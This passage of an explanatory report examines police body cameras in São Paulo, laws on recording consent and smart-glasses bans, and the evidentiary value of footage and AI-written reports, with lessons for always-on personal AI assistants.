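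The result also weakens in some of the researchers' checks. When they counted killings by month, the preferred estimate dropped to 36% and was no longer statistically significant. They also left out incidents near the boundaries between areas, in case officers with cameras had shifted trouble into areas without them. Leaving out everything within 500 meters of a boundary reduced the estimate to 38%, which was also not significant. Fagundes and colleagues call these boundary estimates stable, which somewhat overstates how well the result holds up.

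The estimate for low-income precincts looks too large. The preferred method gives 0.56 deaths prevented by cameras every two months, but the average there was only 0.45. This is possible only if killings would have risen without cameras.

The order of the rollout could also bias the estimate, because headquarters sent cameras first to units that killed more people. Lasting differences between units don't bias it, since the method compares changes. But if some units got cameras early because they had just had an unusually deadly year, killings there would probably have fallen back even without cameras.

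The researchers reply that headquarters fixed the list and announced it about eight months before the cameras arrived, so local commanders could not have requested cameras in response to a sudden spike. They also found that killings had been rising slightly faster in the areas due to get cameras, and argue that this would hide part of the cameras' effect. But a temporary spike would also look like a slight rise before the cameras arrived.

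SB24Horas, a news site, reports that the cameras were among a series of measures the force adopted from 2020 to reduce killings. Any that targeted the deadliest units when their cameras arrived could explain some of the result, but measures that applied everywhere can't, because they also reached the comparison precincts.

The claim about race needs more caution than the overall result. Fagundes and colleagues write that the reduction was "entirely driven" by fewer killings of Black people and that racial disparities disappeared. But the estimate for White people, a fall of 25%, is so uncertain that the true fall could also be 72%. The disparity claim also compares deaths per precinct, not risk per resident, so similar numbers don't necessarily mean similar risks. Most of the people saved were probably Black, because most of the victims were Black, but the study can't really show whether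 cameras protected Black people proportionally more than White people.

Still, every version of the main estimate shows a fall of between 34% and 52%. Another study of São Paulo's police, *Impacto do uso das câmeras operacionais* (2025), compared battalions with and without cameras and also found fewer deaths with them. Cameras and the supervision that came with them very likely reduced killings in 2021 and 2022, though perhaps by less than half.

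### Killings rose again under the same cameras

Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* gives yearly figures for people killed by Military Police officers on duty. (This is a narrower count than the 867 above.)

| Year | People killed | Continuously recording cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 716 | Before the program |
| 2020 | 659 | Program begins |
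| 2021 | 430 | Main rollout from June |
| 2022 | 256 | Whole metropolitan area by August |
| 2023 | 353 | In use |
| 2024 | 649 | In use |

Killings rose by 154% from 2022 to 2024, almost back to the 2020 level. The earlier fall also looks too large for cameras alone to have caused. Killings dropped by 35% in 2021, when only some units had cameras and the main rollout was just half a year old. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) points out that the pandemic had changed daily life and people's dealings with the police.

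Practically all of the rise happened while the continuously recording cameras were in use, so the new cameras that the state bought in 2024, which don't record continuously, can't explain much of it. The state signed the new contract in September 2024, but its contracts for the old cameras ran until January and March 2025, and it told the Supreme Court that the old cameras would stay in service until the new ones were working. Some new equipment was going out to units from late November 2024, but the planned start was December 17.

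Many officers had no camera, though. According to state figures the court cites in a second ruling in the same case, also titled *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696* (2024), cameras had reached about 52% of units, and only half the cameras were in use on any shift because the rest were charging or uploading. That left roughly 5,000 in use at a time statewide.

Some of the deadliest policing took place where cameras were scarce. After an officer was killed on the coast around Santos in 2023, the police launched Operation Escudo there and killed 28 people. In a later operation, Verão, they killed 56. In November 2024 a four-year-old boy died during a police action in Santos, and reportedly none of the eight officers involved wore a camera.

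But a lack of cameras can't be the whole explanation. Police killed 393 more people in 2024 than in 2022, and even if all 56 deaths in Operation Verão fell in 2024, they would make up only a seventh of that increase. Five of the ten deadliest battalions in 2024 used cameras. Those five accounted for 120 deaths, including 55 by one riot police battalion, and the other five accounted for 91.

These totals don't show that cameras had stopped working. The deadliest battalions may have been among the first to get them, and not every officer in an equipped battalion wears one. Without cameras, killings might have risen more. Repeating the staggered comparison for 2023 and 2024 could help test this, but the published evaluation ends in August 2022, and by then every precinct in the metropolitan area had cameras, so none were left for comparison.

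Officers had also found ways around continuous recording. Public defenders, who had trouble getting footage at all, analyzed 100 cases from the second half of 2024 and found obstacles to recording or obtaining the images in 68. Officers taking the camera off and leaving it somewhere made up 39% of the main obstacles. Another 32% involved covering the camera or pointing it elsewhere, and in 24% the officer wearing it had moved away. Only 5% involved switching it off. Defenders presumably request footage when they suspect something went wrong, so these cases aren't typical. But they show that a camera may not capture useful video even when officers don't have to start the recording.

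### What changed after 2022

The Omega Research Foundation blames the reversal on weaker political support and oversight. Tarcísio de Freitas questioned the value of body cameras while campaigning for governor and again after winning. The state cut R$37 million from the R$152 million it had planned to spend on cameras in 2023 and replaced Olho Vivo with a broader security technology program, Muralha Paulista.

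Discipline also weakened. The Fórum reports that three types of disciplinary or criminal proceedings against officers fell by between 12% and 49% from 2022 to 2024, and that internal police inquiries reached an eight-year low. Better conduct is an unlikely explanation, since killings had more than doubled.

This explanation fits both the timing and deterrence theory. If officers learned that supervisors were unlikely to punish them, the same camera would restrain them less.

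Another possibility is that the work had become more dangerous. The number of officers killed on duty rose from 6 in 2022 to 14 in 2024. These numbers are small, but an officer who fears being shot may shoot sooner, and Operation Escudo began as a response to an officer's death. More police activity doesn't explain the rise in killings by police, since killings per 1,000 arrests also rose, from 2.3 to 5.3.

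Supervision is probably an important part of the answer, but the evidence can't separate its effect from that of a change in what the government wanted the police to do. A supervisor who reviews footage can discourage force that commanders disapprove of. If commanders send officers on aggressive operations and accept the deaths that result, footage of those operations puts the officers at little risk. Better review wouldn't fix that, because the reviewers work for the same commanders.

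### Why the state wanted different cameras

The news site Brasil de Fato reports that the state's public security department cited short battery life and the cost of storing video as its reasons for giving up continuous recording. Both problems were real. Charging and uploading kept half the cameras off the street at any given time, and most of the footage from a full shift shows nothing anyone will need.

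The savings look modest, though. The old cameras cost R$486 each per month under the 2021 contract, including storage and data transfer. The new Motorola contract costs about R$361 per camera, roughly a quarter less before adjusting for inflation, but the two contracts may not cover exactly the same services. Fagundes and colleagues estimate that the original program's benefits were worth at least eight times its cost, although that figure depends on their uncertain estimate of lives saved.

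An officer or the control center could start the new cameras, which would also keep the 90 seconds before activation. The state also promised that a camera would start by itself if it detected a gunshot or sudden movement, if it came within 50 meters of an ongoing incident, or if an officer had switched it off before an incident was over.

By December 2024 the most important triggers weren't ready. Motorola was still studying whether gunshot detection was feasible. The state had dropped the 50-meter trigger because it would start the cameras of officers who were passing by, draining batteries and overloading servers. The state instead proposed a Bluetooth link through which one recording camera would start any others within about ten meters, but the court pointed out that somebody would still have to start the first camera.

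### The Supreme Court case

The public defenders' office and two civil society groups asked the Supreme Court to step in. In the order of December 9, 2024, the court's president, Luís Roberto Barroso, cited 773 killings in the first eleven months of 2024, up from 479 in the same months of 2023. (The order calls this a 46% rise, but those figures give 61%.)

The STF told the state to keep the continuously recording cameras until it had evidence that the replacements worked. The state needed an independent technical audit, followed by a field trial of the new cameras while the old ones stayed in use. It also had to show that the new way of starting recordings worked better than the existing system.

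This was a sensible standard, since at least some evidence supported the existing cameras and almost none supported the new triggers. Barroso's reasoning was weaker when he cited the rise in killings as a reason to keep the old model, because killings had risen under that model. The rise was a better argument for stronger supervision, which the order also addressed by requiring the state to publish figures on officers disciplined for misusing cameras.

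The order also made cameras compulsory in all police operations. The state objected that it had carried out more than 484,000 operations in eleven months. In the second ruling, the STF required cameras only in large operations to restore public order, similar operations in vulnerable communities, and responses to attacks on police. This requirement applied only in regions where cameras were available.

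The parties settled in May 2025, and Barroso announced his approval on May 8, as Correio da Manhã (2025) reported. The settlement, the STF's *Termo de Audiência de Conciliação* (2025), allowed the state to bring in the Motorola cameras and required it to increase their number to 15,000. The control center's system must start the camera automatically whenever it dispatches officers. If an officer stops recording during a dispatched incident, the camera must restart within a minute, so the 90-second buffer should cover the gap.

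The parties left out gunshot detection and the side-by-side field trial that the court had demanded in December, and the court never got the proof it had asked for. Instead, the state accepted more detailed rules on supervision. Supervisors in each battalion must review a minimum number of randomly chosen videos. The state must inform prosecutors every month of disciplinary cases over camera use and publish reports on them at least twice a year.

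Another rule could help reveal missing videos, which random reviews don't detect in São Paulo or New York. The state must count how often it can't supply requested footage because nobody recorded it, and compare that count with the number of disciplinary cases it opens as a result.

### The position in 2026

According to an August 2026 report to the Supreme Court, more than 93% of recordings were activated remotely (Nogueira, 2026, *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais*). The state appears to have solved much of the technical problem it had in 2024, and recordings now depend much less on an officer remembering to press a button.

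But 93% is a share of existing recordings, so it excludes encounters that nobody recorded. The figure would even improve if officers pressed the button less. Suppose the system starts 930 recordings and officers start 70, for a remote share of 93%. If officers then start only 35, the remote share rises to 96%, although 35 encounters go unrecorded. The most worrying gap is a street stop that an officer never reports to the control center.

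Police still kill people with their cameras off. In July 2026, officers killed a man in the east of São Paulo city and said in their report that they had switched on their cameras only after the shooting, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Homem é morto por PMs na zona leste de São Paulo* (2026). If they switched them on within 90 seconds of the shots and the buffer worked, the video may still include the shots. With continuous recording, capturing the shots would not have depended on either condition.

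Cameras that are on don't always restrain officers either. That same month, Jornal de Brasília's *Câmera corporal grava policial militar de SP fazendo roleta-russa com adolescente* (2026) reported that footage from officers' own cameras had exposed one of them pretending to play Russian roulette with a revolver against a teenager's head. In another case, body camera footage showed that a young man had surrendered before police killed him in the Paraisópolis neighborhood. The officers were tried and acquitted, according to O Tempo's *Novas imagens de câmeras de PMs mostram jovem rendido* (2026).

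Ribeiro (2026) reports in *Congresso travou regulação de câmeras corporais enquanto letalidade policial batia recorde* that Brazil still has no federal law on police body cameras. The rules therefore vary between states. Police in Pará, for example, record whole shifts, according to Correio Braziliense's *Como funciona o uso de câmeras corporais pelas polícias militares no Brasil* (2026).

### An assistant has no supervisor

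The early fall in killings is the best evidence that continuous recording can restrain the person wearing the camera. But São Paulo's officers had supervisors who were supposed to watch the footage and could discipline them. The owner of a Bee has no supervisor, so the São Paulo result gives little reason to expect owners to treat other people better.

The reversal matters more for employers. A care company could give its staff AI assistants that record every visit, and software could flag rough handling or insults. If managers stopped acting on the alerts, staff would probably notice, and the devices would lose much of their effect while still recording every patient. If managers wanted visits cut short, they could use the same records to pressure staff who stayed too long. An outside body with access to the logs, like the prosecutors who receive reports on São Paulo's disciplinary cases,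 would offer some protection against both problems.

The São Paulo cameras also provide little evidence about continuous listening, because they recorded silent video until an officer turned on the sound. A Bee only listens, and friends or coworkers may find it more intrusive to have everything they say recorded than to be filmed without sound.

The practical problems that pushed São Paulo away from continuous recording are also much smaller for an assistant like the Bee. Its battery can last for weeks, and a written summary of a conversation takes up almost no storage. Police forces have to weigh the expense of recording everything, but an assistant's owner pays almost nothing extra for it, so any limit will have to come from the owner, the maker or the law.

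## Notice, consent and places where recording must stop

People recorded by a police camera can rarely refuse. They may be told about the recording, and a few groups, such as crime victims, can ask the officer to stop. People recorded by someone's personal AI assistant sometimes have a stronger legal right to refuse, because some places make it a crime to record a private conversation unless everyone agrees. But they are much less likely to find out they were recorded.

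### What people can ask of a police officer

Illinois has one of the more detailed laws. Besides requiring a 30-second buffer, it requires officers to tell people they are being recorded wherever those people can reasonably expect privacy, such as at home. The recording must show that the officer gave notice. Officers can delay the notice in an emergency, and they don't have to give it on a public street.

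An Illinois officer must switch the camera off when talking to a confidential informant, or when a victim, a witness or someone reporting a crime asks. The officer should record the request first, so that it's harder to falsely claim later that someone asked. The officer can keep recording in an emergency, or with reasonable suspicion that the person asking has committed a crime, and should then give the reason on camera. Suspects can't stop the recording, which seems right because an officer who wanted the camera off could otherwise pressure a suspect into asking.

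The American Civil Liberties Union's model act for body cameras requires officers to ask apparent victims whether they want the camera off, and to ask occupants the same before entering a home in a non-emergency. This is better for victims than expecting them to ask, since someone who has just been attacked is unlikely to know the rule.

Other exemptions depend on the subject or the place. New York's police don't record strip searches or interviews with victims of sex crimes. Seattle's police manual has barred recording inside medical and counseling facilities except for a direct law enforcement purpose, such as a crime in progress. Each exemption makes officers somewhat less accountable. Homes are the hardest case, because people have the most privacy to lose there and there may be no other witness if an officer misbehaves.

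### Recording law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act is a one-party consent law. Under section 2511, a private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have a similar rule.

Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" unless every party consents, with a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in jail. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation. A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it should reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it, so the law probably covers a conversation in a kitchen but not one on a crowded train.

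An announcement therefore matters a great deal in California, because people who keep talking after an assistant's owner says it is listening can hardly claim they didn't expect it to be.

One-party consent suits someone who decides to record a phone call. It fits continuous listening less well, because a device's owner moves in and out of conversations all day. The microphone may pick up the owner's chat with a colleague and also a conversation at the next table, to which the owner is not a party.

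### When EU data-protection law applies to a wearer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings of identifiable people but exempts a private person's "purely personal or household activity". The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted by the board of European privacy regulators in October, applies this exemption to wearers who share a video only with a friend or use the glasses for translation in a private setting. A wearer who posts the video on a public account, or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes, loses the exemption. That wearer becomes a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and must tell people about the recording.

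It is less clear whether the exemption covers someone who records strangers all day and shares nothing. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech man whose fixed home camera also filmed the public path outside, although he had installed it to catch whoever was attacking his house. An always-on camera in the street looks at least as intrusive. The board cites the case and wants the exemption read narrowly, but in its examples, whether the exemption applies depends mostly on what the wearer does with the recording.

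Manufacturers and AI providers get no such exemption. The EDPB considers a provider a controller when, for example, it answers the wearer's question by analyzing an image from the glasses that shows other people. The provider can't rely on the wearer to inform those people. So a dinner guest may have no data-protection claim against the friend who recorded them but a good one against a company they have never dealt with.

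The statement is not binding. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board also thinks companies would find it "particularly difficult" to justify training AI on bystanders' data as a legitimate interest. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments moved the other way in October, backing changes that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Their text, which is not yet law, also drops an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed.

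### The Stockholm ticket inspectors

Stockholm's public transport company, SL, gave its ticket inspectors cameras that recorded images and sound throughout each shift. The cameras overwrote the recording after one minute unless the inspector saved it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026). SL told inspectors to save recordings when they issued a fine or faced a threat.

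Sweden's privacy regulator fined the company SEK 16 million, including SEK 4 million for not telling passengers enough. In the dispute that followed, SL argued that it had collected the data indirectly (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). Article 14 of the GDPR, which covers data obtained from another source, often lets a company wait up to a month before informing people, and it doesn't require the company to inform them at all if that would take disproportionate effort. Article 13, which covers data collected directly from the person, does not allow this delay.

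The Court of Justice ruled on December 18, 2025 that Article 13 applies. Filming someone counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know they are being filmed. The judges reasoned that the company's reading could allow hidden surveillance.

Passengers must therefore get certain information immediately. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2025), a press release on the judgment, lists what the duty covers:

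- who the controller is and how to contact it
- the purpose of the recording and its legal basis
- who will receive the data, and how long the controller will keep it
- the right to ask for access and deletion

Nobody can recite all that information during a ticket check. The court accepted a layered approach: a warning sign gives the most important points, and the rest is available somewhere easy to access. A uniform badge with a link to a web page might be enough, but passengers must be able to read it.

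The ruling requires notice but not consent, so passengers can't veto the recording. A short buffer probably won't exempt employers, since SL's cameras discarded nearly everything within a minute and still required notice. A care company or shop that gives its staff listening assistants in the EU should plan to tell people at the start of the encounter. The Swedish court still has to decide what happens to the fine.

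### Dinner with four guests

Suppose a host has four guests to dinner at home. Without the host telling anyone, an assistant attached to the host's phone records the conversation from the table and sends the audio to its maker's servers to be transcribed and summarized. New York requires only one party to a conversation to consent to its recording. Germany has both the GDPR and section 201 of its Criminal Code, under which recording someone's privately spoken words without authority is punishable by up to three years in prison.

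| What happens | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The host records at the table | Lawful | Probably a crime |
| The host goes to the kitchen and leaves the phone running | Possibly a felony | Probably a crime |
| One guest objects | The host may carry on | The host must stop recording that guest |
| The host sends the summary to colleagues for work | No consent rule, though other laws may apply | The GDPR probably applies to the host |

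In New York, it matters that the host went to the kitchen, because the state's eavesdropping law applies when someone records a conversation they aren't present for, without the consent of anyone who is. A host who left the phone behind to hear what the guests would say has a serious legal problem. A host who just forgot it could argue that there was no intent. A wristband would have gone to the kitchen with the host instead of staying with the guests.

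German law is harder to apply to an assistant that never stores sound. Section 201 covers recording speech onto a sound carrier and using a device to listen to words not meant for the listener. Because the guests meant the host to hear them, a lawyer could argue that using an assistant that only writes a transcript is neither offense. Relying on that argument before a court has accepted it would be unwise.

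If a guest mentions an illness, the transcript contains health data, which the GDPR gives special protection. The host's summary may be exempt as a household record, but the maker, which processes it, probably needs either the guest's explicit consent, which nobody has asked for, or another narrow justification.

A host who wants to stay within the law in both places can tell guests about the assistant when they arrive and turn it off if anyone objects. If one guest objects, the host will usually have to stop recording everybody, because software can't reliably cut one voice out of a conversation. The guests may be recording too. If one person in ten wore such a device, the chance that at least one of four guests had one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

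### Bans on smart glasses

Consent law works badly when people don't know they are being recorded, so courts, schools and other venues have started banning smart glasses. New York's state courts have banned them from all their buildings since July 20, 2026, and visitors must hand them over at the door, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). Courts in England and Wales prohibit using Meta's glasses, Oslo has banned smart glasses in schools, and British cinemas are introducing restrictions. Hamburg's parliament has called for banning the glasses on public transport and in swimming pools. The Dutch privacy regulator examined six models and in November advised people to hold off buying camera glasses for general use. It also urged venues to ban them through house rules.

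ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) reports that Norway's government will ask parliament to temporarily ban smart glasses in places such as healthcare facilities, changing rooms and playgrounds, and possibly also in parks, beaches and shopping centers. The glasses would stay legal for private use, and the government is considering exceptions for vulnerable groups.

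A ban at the door is easy to understand and works even if nobody notices an LED, but staff have to recognize the glasses. HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, found that 65% of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. New York's rule also covers smart glasses with prescription lenses, so a visitor without a spare pair may be unable to see properly during a hearing.

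Most of these rules also don't cover listening devices. New York's covers eyewear and headwear, which on a plain reading leaves out pendants and wristbands, although the courts restrict recording in other ways. A California bill would have covered other wearables as well as glasses. It would have penalized secretly recording people in changing rooms, doctors' offices and similar places, and from 2028 it would have required a light or other recording signal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30 (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He objected that it defined a wearable recording device too broadly and that the state already bars recording people without consent in private spaces.

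Ambrose (2026) makes a similar case in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose wants governments to punish misuse under existing law and pass a general federal privacy law instead of banning particular devices. A rule about eyewear does become outdated, as the pendants show, but existing law mostly helps people who discover the recording. As HateAid's director put it to Soares, "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" Newsom's objection is therefore stronger against the bill's penalties than against its required light, which would have alerted people to recording in a way the existing ban doesn't.

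### Lawsuits against Meta

Several groups have sued to hold the maker responsible instead of the wearer. In Germany, a federation of consumer organizations sued Ray-Ban in November, arguing that buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on November 26 to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by December 24.

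Many of the American plaintiffs own the glasses. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes users who say that intimate footage of them reached paid reviewers abroad. Another owner says the glasses recorded conversations when no one had said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. A third case now includes claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded or used for AI training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. No court has yet established that any of these claims are true.

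The bystander claims matter most for always-on assistants, because bystanders haven't accepted the terms of service that let a company at least argue that an owner consented. If these claims succeed, companies will have a financial reason to capture less from people who aren't their customers.

### From being recorded to being identified

A person who passes a camera wearer in the street is normally anonymous to them. But face recognition software can give the wearer that person's name, and possibly their address or criminal record, before the person has had a chance to object.

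In joint principles on police cameras published in 2015, American civil rights groups called for strict limits on face recognition. Cameras would be most common in heavily policed neighborhoods, they argued, so people there would be identified far more often than people elsewhere. Axon, the largest maker of police cameras, said in 2019 that it would not sell face matching on them, after its ethics board judged the technology too unreliable. Oregon bars police from using face recognition on body camera footage, while a similar California ban expired at the start of 2023. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, but officers in the test did not receive live alerts.

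Even accurate face recognition software can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are on a watchlist. Suppose an officer's camera scans 2,000 faces in a shift, one of them belongs to a person on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand. The software will produce about two false alerts and at most one correct one. If the officer receives the alerts live, they might approach each person flagged expecting someone dangerous.

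Consumer glasses already have most of the parts needed to identify strangers. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face search engine and showed that they could find strangers' names and addresses. Rijo reports that WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation found in June 2026 that Meta's own app had briefly contained a recognition feature, which the company then removed. Hamburg's privacy regulator later found empty face-related database tables in the app. The tables suggest that someone had prepared for face recognition, but they don't show that Meta plans to bring the feature back.

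The law is stricter about face recognition than about recording in general. The GDPR normally forbids processing biometric data to identify someone without explicit consent or another specific exception, and Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they scan someone's face. A passerby can't realistically give explicit consent or sign a release. A notice that a camera is recording isn't enough, because someone who accepts being filmed hasn't agreed to be identified. Both laws apply mainly to companies, so a wearer who runs free software at home may fall outside them.

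### Designs that capture less

Makers could reduce the need for consent by capturing less. Some designs limit when the device listens, some limit where its data goes, and others switch it off in certain places.

If a device saves only what follows a trigger phrase, most conversations leave no record. But the microphone still has to listen for the phrase, so bystanders must trust that the device discards everything else, which is the point in dispute in the lawsuit over trigger words. A device that starts recording whenever anyone speaks saves storage and battery but doesn't protect anyone who is talking. Recording only the owner's voice would be better, though the owner's words can still reveal a good deal about the other person, as in "I'm sorry to hear about the divorce."

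With on-device processing, the phone or pendant makes the transcript itself, so its maker never receives bystanders' words and can't train AI on them or lose them in a breach. This excludes the party that bystanders know least about. However, the owner still has the transcript, and consent laws apply to the recording wherever the processing happens.

**Place-based shut-off.** Wang and colleagues propose light-touch signals in public places, some form of negotiation in semi-public ones, and automatic protection in sensitive places such as fitting rooms. Satellite positioning can't reliably distinguish a gym's changing room from its weights area. A transmitter at the door could, but only if every manufacturer agrees to make its devices respond to it. An automatic shut-off would also need exceptions, much like the police rules for hospitals. A patient may want to record a doctor's instructions,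 and software can't easily distinguish that from recording the patient in the next bed.

All of these make the assistant less useful as a memory. In *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems on questions about long streams of everyday conversation, including a simulated year. A simple method, which kept the full text and searched it, consistently beat systems that compressed conversations first. The dialogue was synthetic, partly because real recordings had proved too noisy to transcribe well. Some of the researchers also worked at RayNeo, which makes smart glasses. The result is still plausible, and it gives makers a reason to keep the text of everything people say, though no reason to keep the audio, since the winning method stored only text.

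The most promising compromise may be a pre-event buffer on the device, like the one in SL's cameras, that lets the owner save a conversation after hearing something worth keeping. Under the Stockholm ruling, an employer would still have to tell people about the recording, but those people would have much less to worry about.

### When recording without consent is justified

Requiring everyone's consent would make some assistants useless to disabled people who rely on them. The EDPB lists helping people with disabilities among the uses of smart glasses, including through spoken assistance and real-time hazard warnings. A blind person can't ask everyone on a street for permission before the glasses describe what is ahead, and a deaf person who relies on live captions can't ask everyone in a room before reading what they are saying.

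These uses mostly require the device to process images or sound, not store them. Glasses can warn of a bicycle and discard the image a moment later. A law could widely allow such processing but keep strict rules for storage. This would harm bystanders less than a broad exemption for disabled owners, and help those owners more than a ban. Similarly, a law could let glasses use face recognition to tell a blind wearer when a friend approaches, provided the friend has agreed to be in the system. Memory loss is harder to accommodate this way, because people who have it need the stored record.

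Protection from abuse is the other strong case for secret recording. Someone whose partner threatens them can't announce the recording without losing the evidence and perhaps provoking an attack. Section 633.5 makes an exception to California's all-party rule, allowing a participant to secretly record a conversation to get evidence that they reasonably believe relates to certain crimes by the other person, including domestic violence and violent felonies. In Germany the same person would have to rely on a general defense such as necessity, and would learn only afterwards whether a court accepted it.

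California's exception only partly fits an always-on assistant, because it depends on why the person recorded. Someone who starts recording during a threat has a clear purpose, but an assistant that was already running recorded the threat along with months of ordinary life. That recording may still be the only evidence, since people don't always see an assault coming.

Abusers can use the same devices. A sociologist's report that the EDPB published alongside its statement found that people sometimes use smart glasses to watch and gather evidence on each other, and that some are much better at using them than others. A controlling partner could insist that the other wear the assistant and keep it on all day, then read the summaries each evening. One-party consent would often permit the recording, because the wearer takes part in the conversations and has agreed to record them, at least formally.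 California's approach works better here than a general freedom to record, because it protects someone collecting evidence of a crime but doesn't extend that protection to someone who only wants to keep watch.

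## What recordings prove, and what AI-written reports add

People put up with being recorded partly because a recording may later show what happened. Police footage can do that in a single dispute, but researchers have found that it has little effect on charges or convictions across many criminal cases. Police departments now use software to write reports from their footage and to search it for misconduct. The resulting records can be wrong even when the footage is accurate.

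### Charges, pleas and convictions

In 2023, the criminologists Petersen and Lu pooled 12 studies of how body cameras affect court outcomes, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The College of Policing (2026), the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarizes their results in *Body-worn cameras*. On average, cameras had no statistically significant effect on charging decisions, guilty pleas, convictions or how long cases took. The estimates leaned toward more charges and convictions but were too uncertain to rely on.

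Domestic violence may be an exception. In Phoenix, according to CrimeSolutions, partner-violence cases in which officers used cameras led to charges, guilty pleas and guilty verdicts more often than cases without cameras. This makes sense because victims sometimes withdraw their accounts, while a video of their injuries and first words remains. But the domestic violence studies generally lacked random assignment, and Petersen and Lu couldn't tell whether cameras work better in these cases or whether weaker studies exaggerate the effect. For example, an officer who sees a bruise may be more likely to record, and the bruise would help the prosecution even without a video.

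In *Rapid Evidence Assessment on the use of DNA and body-worn cameras*, a review for the British government, Hodgkinson, Ayres and Hopkins (2025) also found inconsistent effects. They point out that few studies check whether anyone used the footage. Many count a case as a camera case if an officer wore one. If such a study finds no effect, the video may not have helped, or nobody may have recorded or watched it.

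A randomized trial in Western Australia has the same problem but gives more detail. *The results of a randomized controlled trial of police body-worn video* (Clare, Henstock and colleagues, 2019) covers 498 officers over six months in 2016. Each day was randomly assigned to be a camera day or a non-camera day for all of them. Defendants pleaded guilty to 65.3% of offences from camera days and 63.9% from other days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conviction rate was 76.3% for both.

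Defendants who pleaded guilty did so slightly earlier in cases from camera days. In those cases, 91.0% of guilty pleas came by the sixth court appearance, compared with 87.7% in the others. Earlier pleas could save courts and witnesses some time.

The court figures cover every offence the participating units dealt with, whether or not anyone filmed it. Officers mentioned video in the case summary for only 210 cases, and pleas were no more common in those cases. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much a good video helps when a prosecutor has one.

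The conviction rate also leaves out a rise in the number of charges. Officers laid 139.2 charges per 1,000 jobs on camera days and 125.5 on other days, a difference of about 11%. If those extra charges led to convictions at the usual rate, cameras increased the number of people convicted without making any case easier to win.

The clearest benefit was in taking statements. Recording a witness on a phone linked to the camera system took officers 14 minutes on average, while a written statement took 43. Clare and colleagues estimate that this saved 328 hours on camera days. However, officers may have recorded the simpler interviews, and someone later has to listen to the recording, whereas they could have skimmed a written statement.

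### Complaints and lawsuits

Footage seems more useful for investigating complaints against officers. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) used the gradual rollout of cameras in Chicago to study how complaints ended. With cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence, and more complaints led to discipline.

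It makes sense that video would help more in complaints against officers than in criminal court. Most defendants in the Australian trial pleaded guilty with or without cameras, so video could change few outcomes. A complaint often sets one person's word against an officer's, and the investigator has a strong reason to watch the recording.

Footage can also protect officers. The Council on Criminal Justice describes a study of excessive-force lawsuits in US federal courts, which found that only certain kinds of body camera video could help defendants win before trial.

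### A camera that doesn't show its wearer

A body camera shows little of the officer wearing it, so someone judging an encounter from the footage may see the suspect step forward but miss that the officer stepped forward first.

For *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants in total. Participants watched an incident filmed either by a body camera or by a dashboard camera, which shows the officer from outside. Those who saw the body camera version judged the officer's actions less intentional, both in staged videos and in real police footage. The researchers attribute part of the effect to how little of the wearer the viewer can see.

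Participants in these experiments rated short clips. Jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers, which might shrink the effect. Still, the bias favors the wearer, and the obvious remedy is to show a second angle whenever another officer's camera or a bystander's phone recorded the same moment.

### Watching the video before giving a statement

An officer who watches the footage before giving a statement can correct honest mistakes about times, what was said and the order of events. But the officer can also adjust the account to fit the video, or come to remember the video instead of the event.

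Letting officers watch the recording before they give their account is a serious problem in force cases, because American courts ask what a reasonable officer at the scene would have perceived. The camera may have captured a phone that the officer took for a gun, or a knife the officer never noticed. Once the officer has watched the recording, nobody can cleanly separate what the officer saw at the time from what the officer learned afterwards.

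Errors in an AI-written report can distort people's memory of an incident. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report of the incident that was either accurate or contained errors, then took memory tests. Those who read the false details remembered the incident less accurately. The errors also changed how they perceived it, especially if they strongly identified with the police.

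The researchers also tried asking participants to look for errors and showing them body camera footage. Both safeguards largely worked. Footage can therefore correct a memory as well as distort one, if it shows the disputed detail.

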